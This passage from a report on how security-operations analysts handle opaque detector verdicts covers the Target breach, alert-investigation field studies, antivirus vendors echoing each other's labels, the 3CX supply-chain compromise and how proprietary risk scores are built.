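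On November 30, the attackers installed software to carry stolen card numbers out of Target's network. The FireEye system raised an alert with the generic label "malware.binary," followed by details that included the addresses of the servers to which the attackers planned to send the data. The attackers then installed further versions, which set off more alerts, all at the highest severity level. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore noticed the first alert and notified the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which did not intervene. Card numbers began leaving the network on December 2. Target learned of the theft only after the US Department of Justice contacted it on December 12. The attackers took 40 million card numbers and 70 million other customer records.

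The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off, so the malware would stay in place until a person acted. Two security consultants quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. The function was known for mistaking legitimate data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target's setting was therefore normal and is not evidence of unusual distrust.

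Nobody outside Target knows exactly why the Minneapolis team held back. Target's spokeswoman said that the team evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up, which would mean the team did not simply overlook the alert. Whether its decision was a dismissal or an override depends on how much evidence it gathered first, which she did not disclose. The two consultants thought the label was part of the problem, because security staff don't get excited about generic alerts that come with little information. They also estimated, as outsiders, that Target received hundreds of such alerts a day.

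Bloomberg Businessweek reported two other possible reasons. People familiar with Target's security operations said that staff may still have been skeptical of the new system, and the SOC's manager had left in October, leaving the post vacant. The US Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) raises the possibility that Target's staff took the alert for a false positive because the system raised alerts so often. The report draws on press coverage and published expert analyses, so it is not independent confirmation.

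The Target case shows that a correct alert with the highest severity can reach the right team and still prompt no effective response. It is weaker evidence that opacity was the cause. The alert's label gave no reason, but the team had server addresses to investigate, and Target's antivirus software had flagged suspicious behavior on the same server around the same time.

The FireEye alert is also not clearly a case of machine learning. The system ran incoming files on virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and watched what they did. The press accounts don't explain how it turned this behavior into a verdict, so although the product was opaque to its users, it may not have relied on a learned model. The alert is also famous only because of the theft that followed. Without a count of the similar alerts that the team rightly set aside that autumn, we can't tell how unreasonable its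 habits were.

### Alerts from rules that analysts wrote

Workload alone might account for failures like Target's. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on the website DataBreaches, staff at the retailer Neiman Marcus ignored almost 60,000 alerts during another breach because they took them for false positives. A team with that many alerts might well neglect even those with clear reasons.

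But workload is not the whole explanation, because the Oxford interviewees thought more highly of some types of alert than others. The incident responder who could not respect unexplained alerts had "high respect" for alerts from correlation rules that combine events from several platforms. A lead analyst at another provider said the team's own rules had proved effective "just because you are generating that event yourself." SOCs usually keep a fairly large set of these custom alerts and expect analysts to react to them at once.

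This comparison is useful because the same people judged both kinds of alert, with the same queue and the same number of hours. However, it cannot isolate the effect of knowing the reason, because correlation rules differ from closed signatures in other ways. Analysts design them for one organization, so they should produce fewer benign triggers. They also require several pieces of evidence to agree, which should make them more precise. But many take alerts from closed products as input, so they may inherit those products' errors. The analysts may therefore respect these rules as much for their accuracy as for their transparency, and perhaps partly out of pride in their own work.

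Workload clearly contributes. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that if a signature fires constantly, "nobody's got the time to review all of them." That would be true whether or not analysts could read the signature. The security vendor Vectra AI's page *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* cites a 2026 survey of 307 practitioners by SANS and Anvilogic, in which 66 percent of false positives came from vendor-provided rules. The figure fits the Oxford interviews, but it doesn't show that vendors write worse rules unless we also know what share of all alerts their rules raise. If they raised two thirds of all alerts, we would expect them to produce about two thirds of the false positives.

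Transparency matters most in practice once an alert has become a nuisance. A team that can read a noisy rule can add an exclusion for the harmless activity and keep the rest of the rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give the example of a rule in the public Sigma collection that fires when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft Defender remove its scheduled tasks and add them again, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded actions by machine accounts and wrote the reason into the rule. An analyst who doesn't know what triggers a closed signature can't make such a precise correction, and may have to choose between switching the alert off and ignoring it.

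Exclusions are also risky, because each one dismisses in advance every future event that fits it. Over nine years, the maintainers of the Sigma collection added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions are still in force three years after someone adds them. Among exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1 percent would also let through an attacker with no special privileges who chose the right file name. Analysts on shift may behave differently from the maintainers of a public collection. But these maintainers could see exactly why an alert fired, and they still narrowed it and rarely went back to check.

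## How analysts re-check a verdict with familiar tools

An analyst who neither closes an unexplained alert nor accepts its verdict has to work out what happened using familiar records and lookup services, which is slow. In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigation, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose a network security product raises an alert because a laptop in an accounts department connected to an outside server. The product gives the connection a score of 92 out of 100 and the verdict "malicious," with no reason. The order varies between SOCs and analysts, but the steps below are typical.

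The analyst first opens the raw event, the log record behind the alert. It shows the time, the two addresses, how much data went each way and whether the firewall allowed the connection. Several megabytes going out to an unfamiliar server would support the verdict. A blocked connection doesn't refute it, because something on the laptop still tried to connect. The record can refute the verdict if the product misread the event, as happened with the "drop table" furniture sales.

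Next the analyst looks up which machine this is and who uses it, usually in an asset database. If the address belongs to a security scanner, or to a server that relays web traffic for the whole office, the verdict may not concern the laptop. If it belongs to a payroll laptop whose owner is on leave, an innocent explanation is less likely. The owner or a colleague may also know of legitimate local activity that explains the connection.

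Logs from the minutes before and after the connection are often the best evidence because they can show what caused it. The verdict looks right if the program that opened the connection arrived as an email attachment, or if the laptop contacts the same server every minute through the night. It looks weaker if the browser made the connection while loading a news page full of advertisements. Missing logs neither confirm nor refute the verdict.

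The analyst then looks up the server in reputation services, which collect reports about addresses, websites and files. VirusTotal, a widely used one, checks a file or web address with dozens of security products and lists each one's verdict. If the laptop downloaded a file, the analyst can search for its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, without uploading the file. The original verdict is more credible if several unrelated products also flag the file or server, and less credible if a well-known software company uses the address for updates. A lack of detections proves little, because an attacker can build a new file or rent a new server for each victim.

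Past tickets may show how colleagues handled the same server. If an earlier ticket ended in a confirmed intrusion, the current one is urgent. If a colleague traced the earlier connection to an accounting package's update service, the verdict is probably wrong, provided this laptop runs the same package. A ticket closed as a "known false positive" without a named cause adds little, because the colleague may not have checked.

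Many alerts have no such history. *SherAgent* reports that over half of a random sample of 596 alerts were appearing for the first time. Some of the others recurred for more than seven days, which the paper interprets as a sign that someone had misidentified the source of an attack or failed to contain it. A recurring alert is therefore not necessarily harmless.

Finally, the analyst decides whether to close the alert or escalate it, and writes up the ticket. The strongest reason to override the verdict is a specific explanation for the activity, such as a known person running a named program for a known purpose. A search that found nothing malicious is a weaker reason, especially if some of the logs were missing. The ticket should include the explanation and the location of the evidence so that a colleague can repeat the check. If it contains only "benign, no threat found," the next analyst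 can't see the reason for the decision, just as the first analyst couldn't see the reason for the model's verdict.

### How much analysts check in practice

A manager with 20 years in security told Mink and colleagues, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." The remark is about analysts who are about to act on an alert, so it isn't evidence of how carefully they check the alerts they mean to close.

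Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and saw their colleagues switch manually between the SIEM, public lookup services and internal tools, each of which held part of the answer. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) lists the same manual cross-referencing among the frustrations found during six months in a multinational company's SOC. The two studies share an author, so they are not entirely independent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, reports that first-tier analysts combined formal procedures with their knowledge of local systems, users and recurring alerts.

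The most detailed measurements come from Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*. They asked five junior analysts at a commercial SOC to think aloud while investigating alerts. The researchers took 178 alerts from the SOC's normal work and produced 22 more by replaying traffic from ten attacks. Two analysts investigated each alert, which gave 400 investigations. The researchers recorded whether the analyst looked at four kinds of evidence:

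| Evidence | Attack alerts (44 investigations) | Other alerts (356 investigations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects and whether it applies to this customer | 80% | 49% |
| Related alerts, earlier or at the same time | 50% | 48% |
| Behavior of the internal machine | 98% | 97% |
| Signs of the attack itself, such as a known malicious address | 89% | 54% |

Analysts almost always looked at the machine's behavior, mostly in the SIEM. They checked outside services such as VirusTotal for signs of an attack in 80 percent of attack-alert investigations and 35 percent of the others. The median investigation took four actions, but the median for attack alerts was eight.

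This SOC used open-source rules, so the analysts could have read the logic behind every alert. They still re-checked the alerts, which suggests that opacity is not the only reason analysts re-check. In about half the investigations they did not consult the rule, often because they already knew what usually triggered it. An analyst with an opaque alert has no rule to consult, so they depend more on the other three kinds of evidence.

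The study also shows that some checks are superficial. In 24 investigations, analysts cited a "404" response, meaning the requested page did not exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. That response shows that the laptop did not receive the page, but not why it requested it. Analysts recalled related alerts from memory in 22 percent of investigations, but only once did an analyst search the SIEM to see how often an alert had fired before. Relying on memory is quick and often accurate, but nobody else can check what an analyst remembers.

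Kersten and colleagues then built a tool inside the SIEM that sets out the four kinds of evidence and runs some of the searches, including one for an alert's history. Four other junior analysts used it in 36 investigations and looked at related alerts in 89 percent of them. They needed fewer actions for attack alerts than the first group. But they sometimes kept investigating the simplest harmless alerts after they had enough evidence to close them.

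An earlier experiment from the same group suggests that a more orderly check is also more accurate. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested a four-stage process with ten first-tier analysts and found that following it raised the odds of a correct classification by 167 percent. That would take an analyst who is right 60 percent of the time to about 80 percent. The evidence on the four stages all comes from small groups. The nine people in the 2025 study were interns with about three months' experience, and more senior analysts may have better reasons for skipping steps.

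### When agreement is an echo

A second check is useful only if its result could differ from the detector's. The detector in the earlier example raises 95 true and about 1,000 false alerts a day. Suppose an analyst looks up every alert in a reputation service that flags 80 percent of malicious servers and 5 percent of harmless ones, and whose errors are independent of the detector's. The service will flag 76 of the true alerts and about 50 of the false ones, so an alert that both flag has about a 60 percent chance of being real. If the service only repeats the detector's verdicts, it will flag all of the roughly 1,095 alerts, and the chance stays at 8.7 percent.

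Security products often share verdicts in ways that aren't obvious. Some vendors license their detection engine to others, some brands have the same owner, and some products copy the results of others. *MalDICT* (2023), which presents datasets for research on malicious software, lists 11 antivirus products that use the BitDefender engine to some degree, often together with their own technology. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels, therefore counts matching labels from related products as one vote. An analyst who sees eleven detections on VirusTotal may be looking at far fewer independent judgments.

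In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year and compared the verdicts of 65 engines. Several groups of engines gave very similar sequences of verdicts, including one that contained BitDefender, GData, Emsisoft and eScan. They recommend treating engines in such a group as "redundant votes." They also found that some engines tended to change their verdicts after particular others did.

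Researchers disagree about how much of this is copying. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) credits Zhu's team with showing that label copying is widespread in the industry. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, since two engines could both be following an outside blacklist, one more slowly than the other. Either way, the second verdict gives the analyst no new evidence.

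A 2010 experiment by the security company Kaspersky is better evidence that one company's detections influence others, because Kaspersky knew that the files were harmless. According to its research site, Securelist, staff created 20 clean files, added a fake detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly. After ten days, up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive detection methods probably caused some of these errors. It also competed with the companies it was testing, and its products and theirs may have changed since then.

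The problem extends to web addresses, which are closer to the case of the accounts laptop's connection. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing and Malware URLs* (2022) found highly correlated scanners and warns that they bias any method that counts scanners' votes. Fewer scanners agreed closely on the type of attack than on whether an address was malicious.

None of these studies measured how often a working analyst's lookup returns an echo. Products also disagree a great deal, and even one vendor's products can differ. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 vendors' desktop products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal and found inconsistent results for every vendor. The VirusTotal engines generally caught more malicious files but raised more false alarms. A vendor's VirusTotal result is therefore not a reliable guide to the verdict of the product the SOC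 has bought.

An analyst can avoid being misled by products that repeat each other's verdicts by checking whether the products that agree are related, and by giving more weight to a service that publishes evidence the analyst can check, such as what the file did when it ran. The logs around the event are usually the most independent evidence, because they record activity rather than another company's opinion of it. But if the product that issued the verdict also supplied the logs, they are not fully independent, and a faulty sensor would make both misleading.

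### Correct decisions, weak explanations

Even with good evidence, an analyst may reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Moosmann and colleagues tested this with 12 full-time analysts in one SOC, using six alerts that the SOC had handled weeks before. The analysts had their usual tools, 30 minutes in total and no AI assistance. They classified each alert as a true or false positive and explained why in their own words.

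Three researchers marked an explanation as valid if it showed that the analyst understood why the alert was true or false, or if it would be useful to another analyst. Repeating the alert's name or saying that everything looked normal was not enough. An explanation that accompanied a wrong decision never counted as valid.

| Case | Correct answer | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
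|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Traffic that a firewall rule allows for developers | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | True positive | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated network messages from a Wi-Fi client | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined PowerShell script | True positive | 10 | 4 |

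The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72 (83 percent). They explained 57 of those, and the researchers judged 22 of the explanations valid, which is the 39 percent reported in the paper's summary. (The counts by case add up to 23, a small inconsistency in the paper.) Only 31 percent of the 72 decisions were both correct and had a valid explanation.

The 83 percent should be compared with the 67 percent an analyst would have scored by calling every alert false, since four of the six alerts were false positives. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions, wrong in four and gave no answer in one. The paper's answer key also lists the Windows connectivity checks as a false positive, but a footnote says that the machine should never have sent that traffic and calls it a true alarm.

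Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct decisions. That fits the developer case, which 11 analysts got right but only one could explain. However, the analysts had about five minutes per case, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The analysts also worked alone and could not ask a colleague, as they might on a normal shift.

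How the analysts worked seems to have mattered more than their experience or confidence. The three best compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the asset database and looked for related events. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes, was very confident and did not look at details such as addresses and domains. Many participants complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the asset database.

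For a SOC, this means a correct re-check is weaker evidence of a sound method than it appears. A manager who reviews only whether alerts were closed correctly can't tell an analyst who found the cause from one who guessed well. The difference shows up later, when a colleague relies on the explanation in the old ticket.

### Asking a language model about the evidence

Some analysts now use language models to read the evidence. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the managed security provider eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, so the analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted to discuss.

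In 31 percent of queries, the largest group, analysts asked about commands, typically with questions such as what a command does. Another 22 percent were requests for help with writing, and 11 percent were about code, scripts or search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 percent of queries. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3 percent were requests for a verdict, and these came from just seven analysts.

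Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts prefer evidence that lets them decide for themselves. This is plausible and fits how Kersten's and Moosmann's analysts used their other tools. Analysts often understand a command only after someone has translated it, and they can then check it against the logs.

The setting may also have discouraged analysts from asking the model for verdicts. eSentire barred them from submitting confidential data, and the model could not look up a customer's machines, so it often lacked the context to judge soundly. The study covers volunteers at one company using a 2023 model, and agents that gather evidence automatically can now do much more of the investigation. The researchers also did not measure whether the answers were accurate or led to better decisions.

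The model's judgment can influence an analyst's decision even when the analyst asks only for an explanation. Answers to questions about commands often included the inferred intent, suspicious behavior and recommended next steps. Such an answer could be close to a verdict, and the analyst would still need the logs to check whether it was right.

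## How local knowledge leads analysts to override a verdict

Logs can show that a server sent a large encrypted file to an outside address at two in the morning, but usually not whether the transfer was intended. That may depend on what the server is for, who runs it and whether a backup is due that night. An analyst who knows these things can sometimes correctly override a verdict in a minute. But familiarity can also lead an analyst to clear an attack that arrives inside a trusted program.

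### Facts missing from the vendor's model

In one simple case, a furniture seller's "drop table" orders set off a database-attack alert. The manager who described it to Alahmadi and colleagues called the signature poor but said the team couldn't turn it off, presumably because the same words might one day come from a real attack. So each time the alert fires, someone has to remember that this customer sells furniture.

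Another interviewee's team spent time investigating heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to a different company. They then looked up whether the two companies did business and found that the customer had recently bought the other one. A senior analyst described a customer whose network had no traffic on a Friday because of local working hours. That analyst now starts by reading public information about a customer, including its location and its staff's likely working hours, because the team had been "caught out by that one before."

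A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said a language model "kept flagging our nightly backup jobs as suspicious." Big encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

Of these verdicts, only the one about backups clearly came from a learned model. The furniture alert came from a signature. But a learned detector would have had trouble with all four cases, because vendors train such models on data from many customers to find patterns that hold across them. A large transfer at night may well be a good sign of theft for most of those customers, and nothing in the training data marks this particular transfer as a backup.

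Developers may even remove local details on purpose. For *ContextBuddy*, an experimental assistant for alert investigation, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) left source and destination addresses out of their data so that their models would not become biased toward particular addresses. That makes sense for a model that has to work on other networks, but an analyst may recognize the backup server by its address.

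Some detectors learn what is normal from the customer's own traffic, so the length of the learning period matters. Thirty days of traffic include four or five Fridays but usually only one month-end payroll run, and most likely no annual audit. A longer period covers more of these events, but it also includes habits that the organization has since dropped. No learning period would have helped with the acquired company, because that traffic was new and the explanation for it was a business deal.

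In the Oxford questionnaire, 58 percent of respondents said they used their awareness of regular network activity to process alerts, and 47 percent said they used the tool's severity rating. Fifteen of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changes in the network is difficult but necessary for analyzing an alert.

### How a SOC keeps this knowledge and loses it

Much of what analysts know about a network is what researchers call tacit knowledge, which people can use without having written it down and sometimes without being able to explain it. The developer traffic that nearly all of Moosmann's analysts cleared, but only one could explain, may be an example.

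Analysts can get local knowledge quickly by asking a colleague. A chief information security officer told Alahmadi and colleagues that the in-house SOC was small enough for an analyst to turn around and ask the manager sitting three feet away. This doesn't work when the manager is on leave, and it leaves no record for the next shift. Asset lists and tickets provide a record, but often lack detail. An asset list may give a server's name and owner but omit that the owner exports the whole customer database every quarter.

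When staff leave, a company loses any knowledge they never wrote down. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* cites the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who said turnover was high in its Indian office. The company had built a training assistant that retrieves material from a collection of documents and uses a language model to turn it into lessons and tests. The chief said onboarding was now much faster. An engineer at a managed provider described a similar tool that answers junior analysts' questions about the SOC's many systems, so senior colleagues don't have to. Both accounts come from users and include no measurements, and these tools can only pass on what someone has recorded.

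Sometimes the knowledge exists but never reaches the SOC. One analyst among the Oxford interviewees described a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the short status messages that network devices exchange. The networking team sat next to the analysts and had no idea what was causing it. Somebody had deployed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Customers may not know about changes in their own networks either. A manager at a managed provider said that the team sometimes asks a customer why a server has gone quiet, and the customer has to check.

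Customers also withhold information. An engineer working with classified systems said that security classification may prevent an analyst from ever seeing a customer's network diagrams. A lead analyst at a managed provider said of its customers that "the more they share, the better a job we can do." Customers have good reasons for secrecy, since a network diagram would also help an attacker. But secrecy may leave an outside analyst with far less basis than an in-house one for overriding the same verdict.

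### The 3CX compromise

Local knowledge is most likely to mislead analysts when an attacker uses something the organization already trusts. Administration tools are an obvious choice because they are already installed and staff use them every day. In July 2021, the REvil ransomware group exploited a flaw in Kaseya's VSA, a program that managed service providers use to look after their customers' computers. The attack caused downtime at more than 1,000 companies. VSA normally ran on those computers, so it would have looked familiar to anyone who saw it running.

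The best-documented case of customers overriding correct alerts about trusted software involved the business phone company 3CX in March 2023. Its website claimed 600,000 customers and 12 million users. Attackers had tampered with libraries that the 3CX desktop app loads, and 3CX shipped them in an ordinary signed update. On March 22, the endpoint security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in behavioral detections of the app. These detections respond to what a program does and don't require a known malicious file. SentinelOne's product blocked and quarantined the installers by default.

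Some customers found that their phone app had disappeared and asked about it on 3CX's user forum. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to take it up with that company. The security vendor Fortinet reports that many organizations assumed the alerts were false positives and set exceptions in their security products. On March 29 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the app was connecting to servers controlled by attackers. 3CX confirmed the problem the next day and apologized, acknowledging that antivirus products had flagged the app and in many cases uninstalled it.

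The malware's design made an override look correct. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* explains that the malicious code waited seven days after installation before downloading anything further, so a company that restored the app on March 22 would have had working phones and seen no sign of trouble for a week.

The users had some reason at the time to think the alerts were false positives. Security products make mistakes about popular software. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, noted that Microsoft Defender wrongly classed many Zoom links as malicious in the week of the 3CX disclosure. The 3CX app was signed, it came from the usual source, and the publisher's own forum moderators didn't seem worried. But products from several competing companies, including Sophos and ESET, also flagged it. A detection based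 on what a program does on a customer's machine is less likely to be copied from another vendor than a label for a known file, so this agreement deserved more weight than matching antivirus labels would have.

At least one of the correct verdicts came from a learned model. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) credits machine-learning models trained on billions of samples with blocking the app. The malicious code loaded into memory in a way that thousands of legitimate programs also use. Palo Alto Networks' research team took almost a day to work out what the model had detected, so until then a customer could not have learned the reason even by asking the vendor.

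Meanwhile, the block left one customer without phone calls for a day, and the customer wrote to Palo Alto Networks, "You demolished my call center." A manager in that position might want the app back whatever the verdict. 3CX's web-based app was a less risky way to restore service. 3CX recommended it on March 30 and said that it did 95 percent of what the desktop version did.

It's hard to say how much harm the overrides did. Palo Alto Networks writes that organizations that overrode the block "learned painful lessons," but its article promotes the company's product and gives no figures. 3CX, which had reason to play down the damage, said that the attackers chose which victims would receive the later stages of the attack, and that the vast majority of systems with the files were never infected. If 3CX was right, most customers who overrode the alerts came to little harm, but only because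 the attackers hadn't chosen them.

### What a sound override has to explain

The 3CX customers relied on the fact that their companies used the phone app, which explained why the program was on the machine but not why it would load hidden code into memory. An override is sound only if the local fact explains the specific behavior in the alert, including details such as the destination, account and time. Only some of the cases above pass this test.

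| Alert | Local fact | What the fact explains | What would still need explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database command in a web order | The customer sells a "drop table" | The words that matched | Other database commands in the same order |
| Large encrypted transfer at night | Backups run every night | A transfer from the backup server to its usual destination on schedule | A new destination or a much larger transfer |
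| Heavy traffic to another company | The customer has bought that company | Why the two networks are connected | Which machine is sending the data, and what it is |
| Old version of Java | An older system depends on it | The version number | Java starting a program it has never started before |
| 3CX app loading code into memory | The company uses 3CX | Why the app is installed | The behavior that raised the alert |

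The furniture case passes easily, but the acquisition passes only in part, because an intruder in the newly bought company's network could use the same connection to steal data. An analyst who knew only about the purchase would have reason to expect traffic, but not that much of it.

Fortinet's analysis of the 3CX app suggests a way to apply the test when nobody knows what a program normally does. Its researchers ran the compromised installer on a test machine, and their product soon raised an alert about a network port the app opens to listen for connections. The clean version sets off the same alert, so the cause is the way 3CX built the program, and Fortinet considers an exception for that alert safe. A different alert, of a type Fortinet says is very rarely false, appeared when the last piece of malware, running only in memory, tried to contact the attackers' server. An analyst with an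 older installer and an isolated machine could make the same comparison, although a one-day trial would have missed the second alert because of the seven-day delay.

In this example, a customer who made an exception for the port alert would have been right about that alert but would still have had a compromised phone app. An exception should therefore cover only the behavior that has been explained. Fortinet describes many of the 3CX exceptions as "poorly scoped," meaning they excused too much. Elastic Security Labs advised customers of every security vendor not to make exceptions for alerts about injected code running in the 3CX app.

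Some facts are too general to justify an override. "The vendor has just released an update" would explain almost any change in a program's behavior, so it gives no reason to expect the one in the alert. Analysts can ask whether they would have predicted the behavior from the fact before seeing the alert. A program owner's confirmation helps only if the owner has looked into the behavior. 3CX's moderators presumably knew the app well, but TechTarget could not establish whether the company's security team had investigated customers' reports before CrowdStrike went public.

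### Putting local knowledge into the tools

If analysts keep overriding a tool for the same reason, the obvious remedy is to give the tool the information they are using. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that a vendor could supply a model trained on malware in general, which each customer would then adapt with data from its own network. They also suggest that tools should account for working hours, so that a quiet Friday doesn't raise an alert. They did not build or test such a system.

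Practitioners have similar ideas about language models. Nearly all of the 25 people interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* brought up retrieval, in which software finds relevant local records and gives them to the model with the question. Only one reported using it as a safeguard against errors. Several blamed their own organizations, and one engineer mentioned "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data." Another said that many customers own security products that don't work well together or that they have never deployed. A model also can't retrieve a backup schedule that exists only in an administrator's memory. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and SOCs may have connected more of their records since then.

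ContextBuddy is one of the few attempts with measured results. It suggests which evidence an analyst should look at for a given alert, such as packet counts or traffic content. Singh and colleagues had no records of real analysts' investigations, so they trained software agents by trial and error to request evidence and classify alerts from two public datasets. They then trained ContextBuddy to imitate the agents' choices of evidence. It shows how each piece of evidence counts for or against each type of attack but does not recommend a verdict.

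Thirteen people tried it, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

| | All the evidence, no suggestions | Only the suggested evidence | Suggested evidence, with freedom to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

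Participants made 45 correct decisions out of 52 when they saw only the suggested evidence, compared with 34 when they saw all the evidence. Seven of the 11 additional correct decisions came from difficult false positives, which nobody had classified correctly without help, so the large improvement depends mostly on one kind of case. The gain also disappeared when participants could add evidence themselves, which is the condition closest to a real SOC, where analysts can open more logs. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, and experienced analysts might choose additional evidence better.

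Software agents that worked with ContextBuddy also became more accurate overall. But in about 15 cases, an agent abandoned a correct answer after taking a suggestion, and in four of these it reclassified a real attack as harmless.

ContextBuddy deals with only part of the problem. It learns which kinds of evidence are worth checking, but it contains no facts about a particular organization, and public datasets stripped of addresses could not have supplied any. A version trained on one SOC's own investigations could in principle learn that analysts there check the backup schedule whenever a large transfer happens at night, but it would still need access to an up-to-date schedule. Singh and colleagues expect to retrain their models periodically. A collection of local facts would need at least as much maintenance, and it would depend on the same coworkers who installed a new security tool without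 telling the analysts.

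## Proprietary risk scores and what customers can change

Analysts who repeatedly override the same verdict will want the product to stop making the mistake. Vendors let customers adjust a product's sensitivity and list things it should ignore. They rarely let customers change how the product calculates a score, and they can change the calculation without telling customers.

### From measurements to a number

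CrowdStrike (2016) described how its software scores a Windows program without running it. The software measures features such as how random the data looks in different parts of the file, what images and text the file contains, and what its code is like. Random-looking data can be a sign of malware because attackers often encrypt malicious code to hide it, but legitimate programs can look random too because their makers compress them. The software produces millions of numbers this way, and a couple of thousand of them matter most to the verdict.

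A model then combines these numbers. One common method, XGBoost, builds a large set of decision trees from files that people have labeled clean or malicious. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the measurements and raises or lowers a running total by a small amount. A final step converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

A simpler product might add up points that a person has chosen. It could give the accounts laptop's connection 40 points for a server nobody in the company had contacted before, 30 for the size of the upload and 22 for the hour, for a total of 92. An analyst who saw those three numbers would know what to check. A list of how much each of a thousand trees contributed would be much less useful. CrowdStrike (2022) likewise describes the measurements themselves as thousands of decimal numbers that humans can't read.

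The vendor usually converts the model's output to a convenient scale. In 2026, Cisco published its method for products that include detectors of attacks on AI applications. Cisco runs the model on a large number of harmless events and sets the scale so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. A customer might then log events that score above 0.10, raise alerts above 0.30 and block above 0.50. Cisco bases the scale on harmless traffic because it is plentiful and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

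Such a score measures how rarely a harmless event would score that high, not how likely the event is to be an attack. The detector in the earlier example flags one in 1,000 harmless events, but only 8.7 percent of its alerts are attacks.

Many products also divide the scale into severity bands. ServiceNow's *Configure anomaly score thresholds* (2026) describes an IT monitoring product that splits a scale of 0 to 10 into five levels and labels scores from 8 through 9 "Major" by default. Customers can move the boundaries, so the same score may be urgent in one organization and routine in another.

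The analyst sees the output of this process, typically a score, a severity level and a short description. For alerts from the network security company Darktrace, Palo Alto Networks' *Darktrace Model Breaches* lists a score, the name and description of the model that raised the alert, and the model's priority from 0 to 5.

### Six Navy analysts and two scores

Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs work with scores like these. The analysts had between two months and eight years of experience. The study took place on the National Cyber Range, a closed test network where the team simulated about 1,000 network addresses with users who sent email and browsed the web.

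The analysts used two tools: a commercial product that pulled files out of network traffic and classified them as benign or malicious, and Situ, a government-built tool that scores how unusual each network connection is. After an introduction to each tool and a chance to ask questions, they spent 75 minutes with it, thinking aloud, while the researchers attacked the network. The researchers planted a remote-control program on one machine, scanned for others, stole administrator credentials, moved to a second machine and copied data out.

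The analysts then rated each tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The researchers treat 68 as average and 50 as a failing grade.

| | Commercial file scanner | Situ |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | 1 is benign, 10 is malicious | Higher means more unusual |
| Average usability rating | 56.67 | 65.42 |
| Attacker actions found, all six analysts | 17 | 15 |
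| Average share of an analyst's findings that were false | 28% | 57% |

The analysts had little trouble with the 1-to-10 file score, even if they didn't know how the product calculated it. They distrusted the product's stated confidence in that score, which was always 100 percent. One analyst asked, "Why trust this score?" Oesch and colleagues attribute this distrust to a lack of clarity about how the product generated the confidence figure. The analyst's suspicion still seems reasonable, because a confidence level that never changes can't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

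Situ's anomaly score caused more serious misunderstandings. Some analysts did not distinguish unusual traffic from malicious traffic. They also didn't know how a score related to an attacker's possible actions, or which unusual events to investigate first. One analyst picked a cutoff and ignored events above it if they involved little data, which is risky because an attacker's commands can be very short. Another looked up which part of the model had contributed most to a score but relied mainly on the network addresses. A third understood that a series of anomalies might form one attack but couldn't tell which deserved attention.

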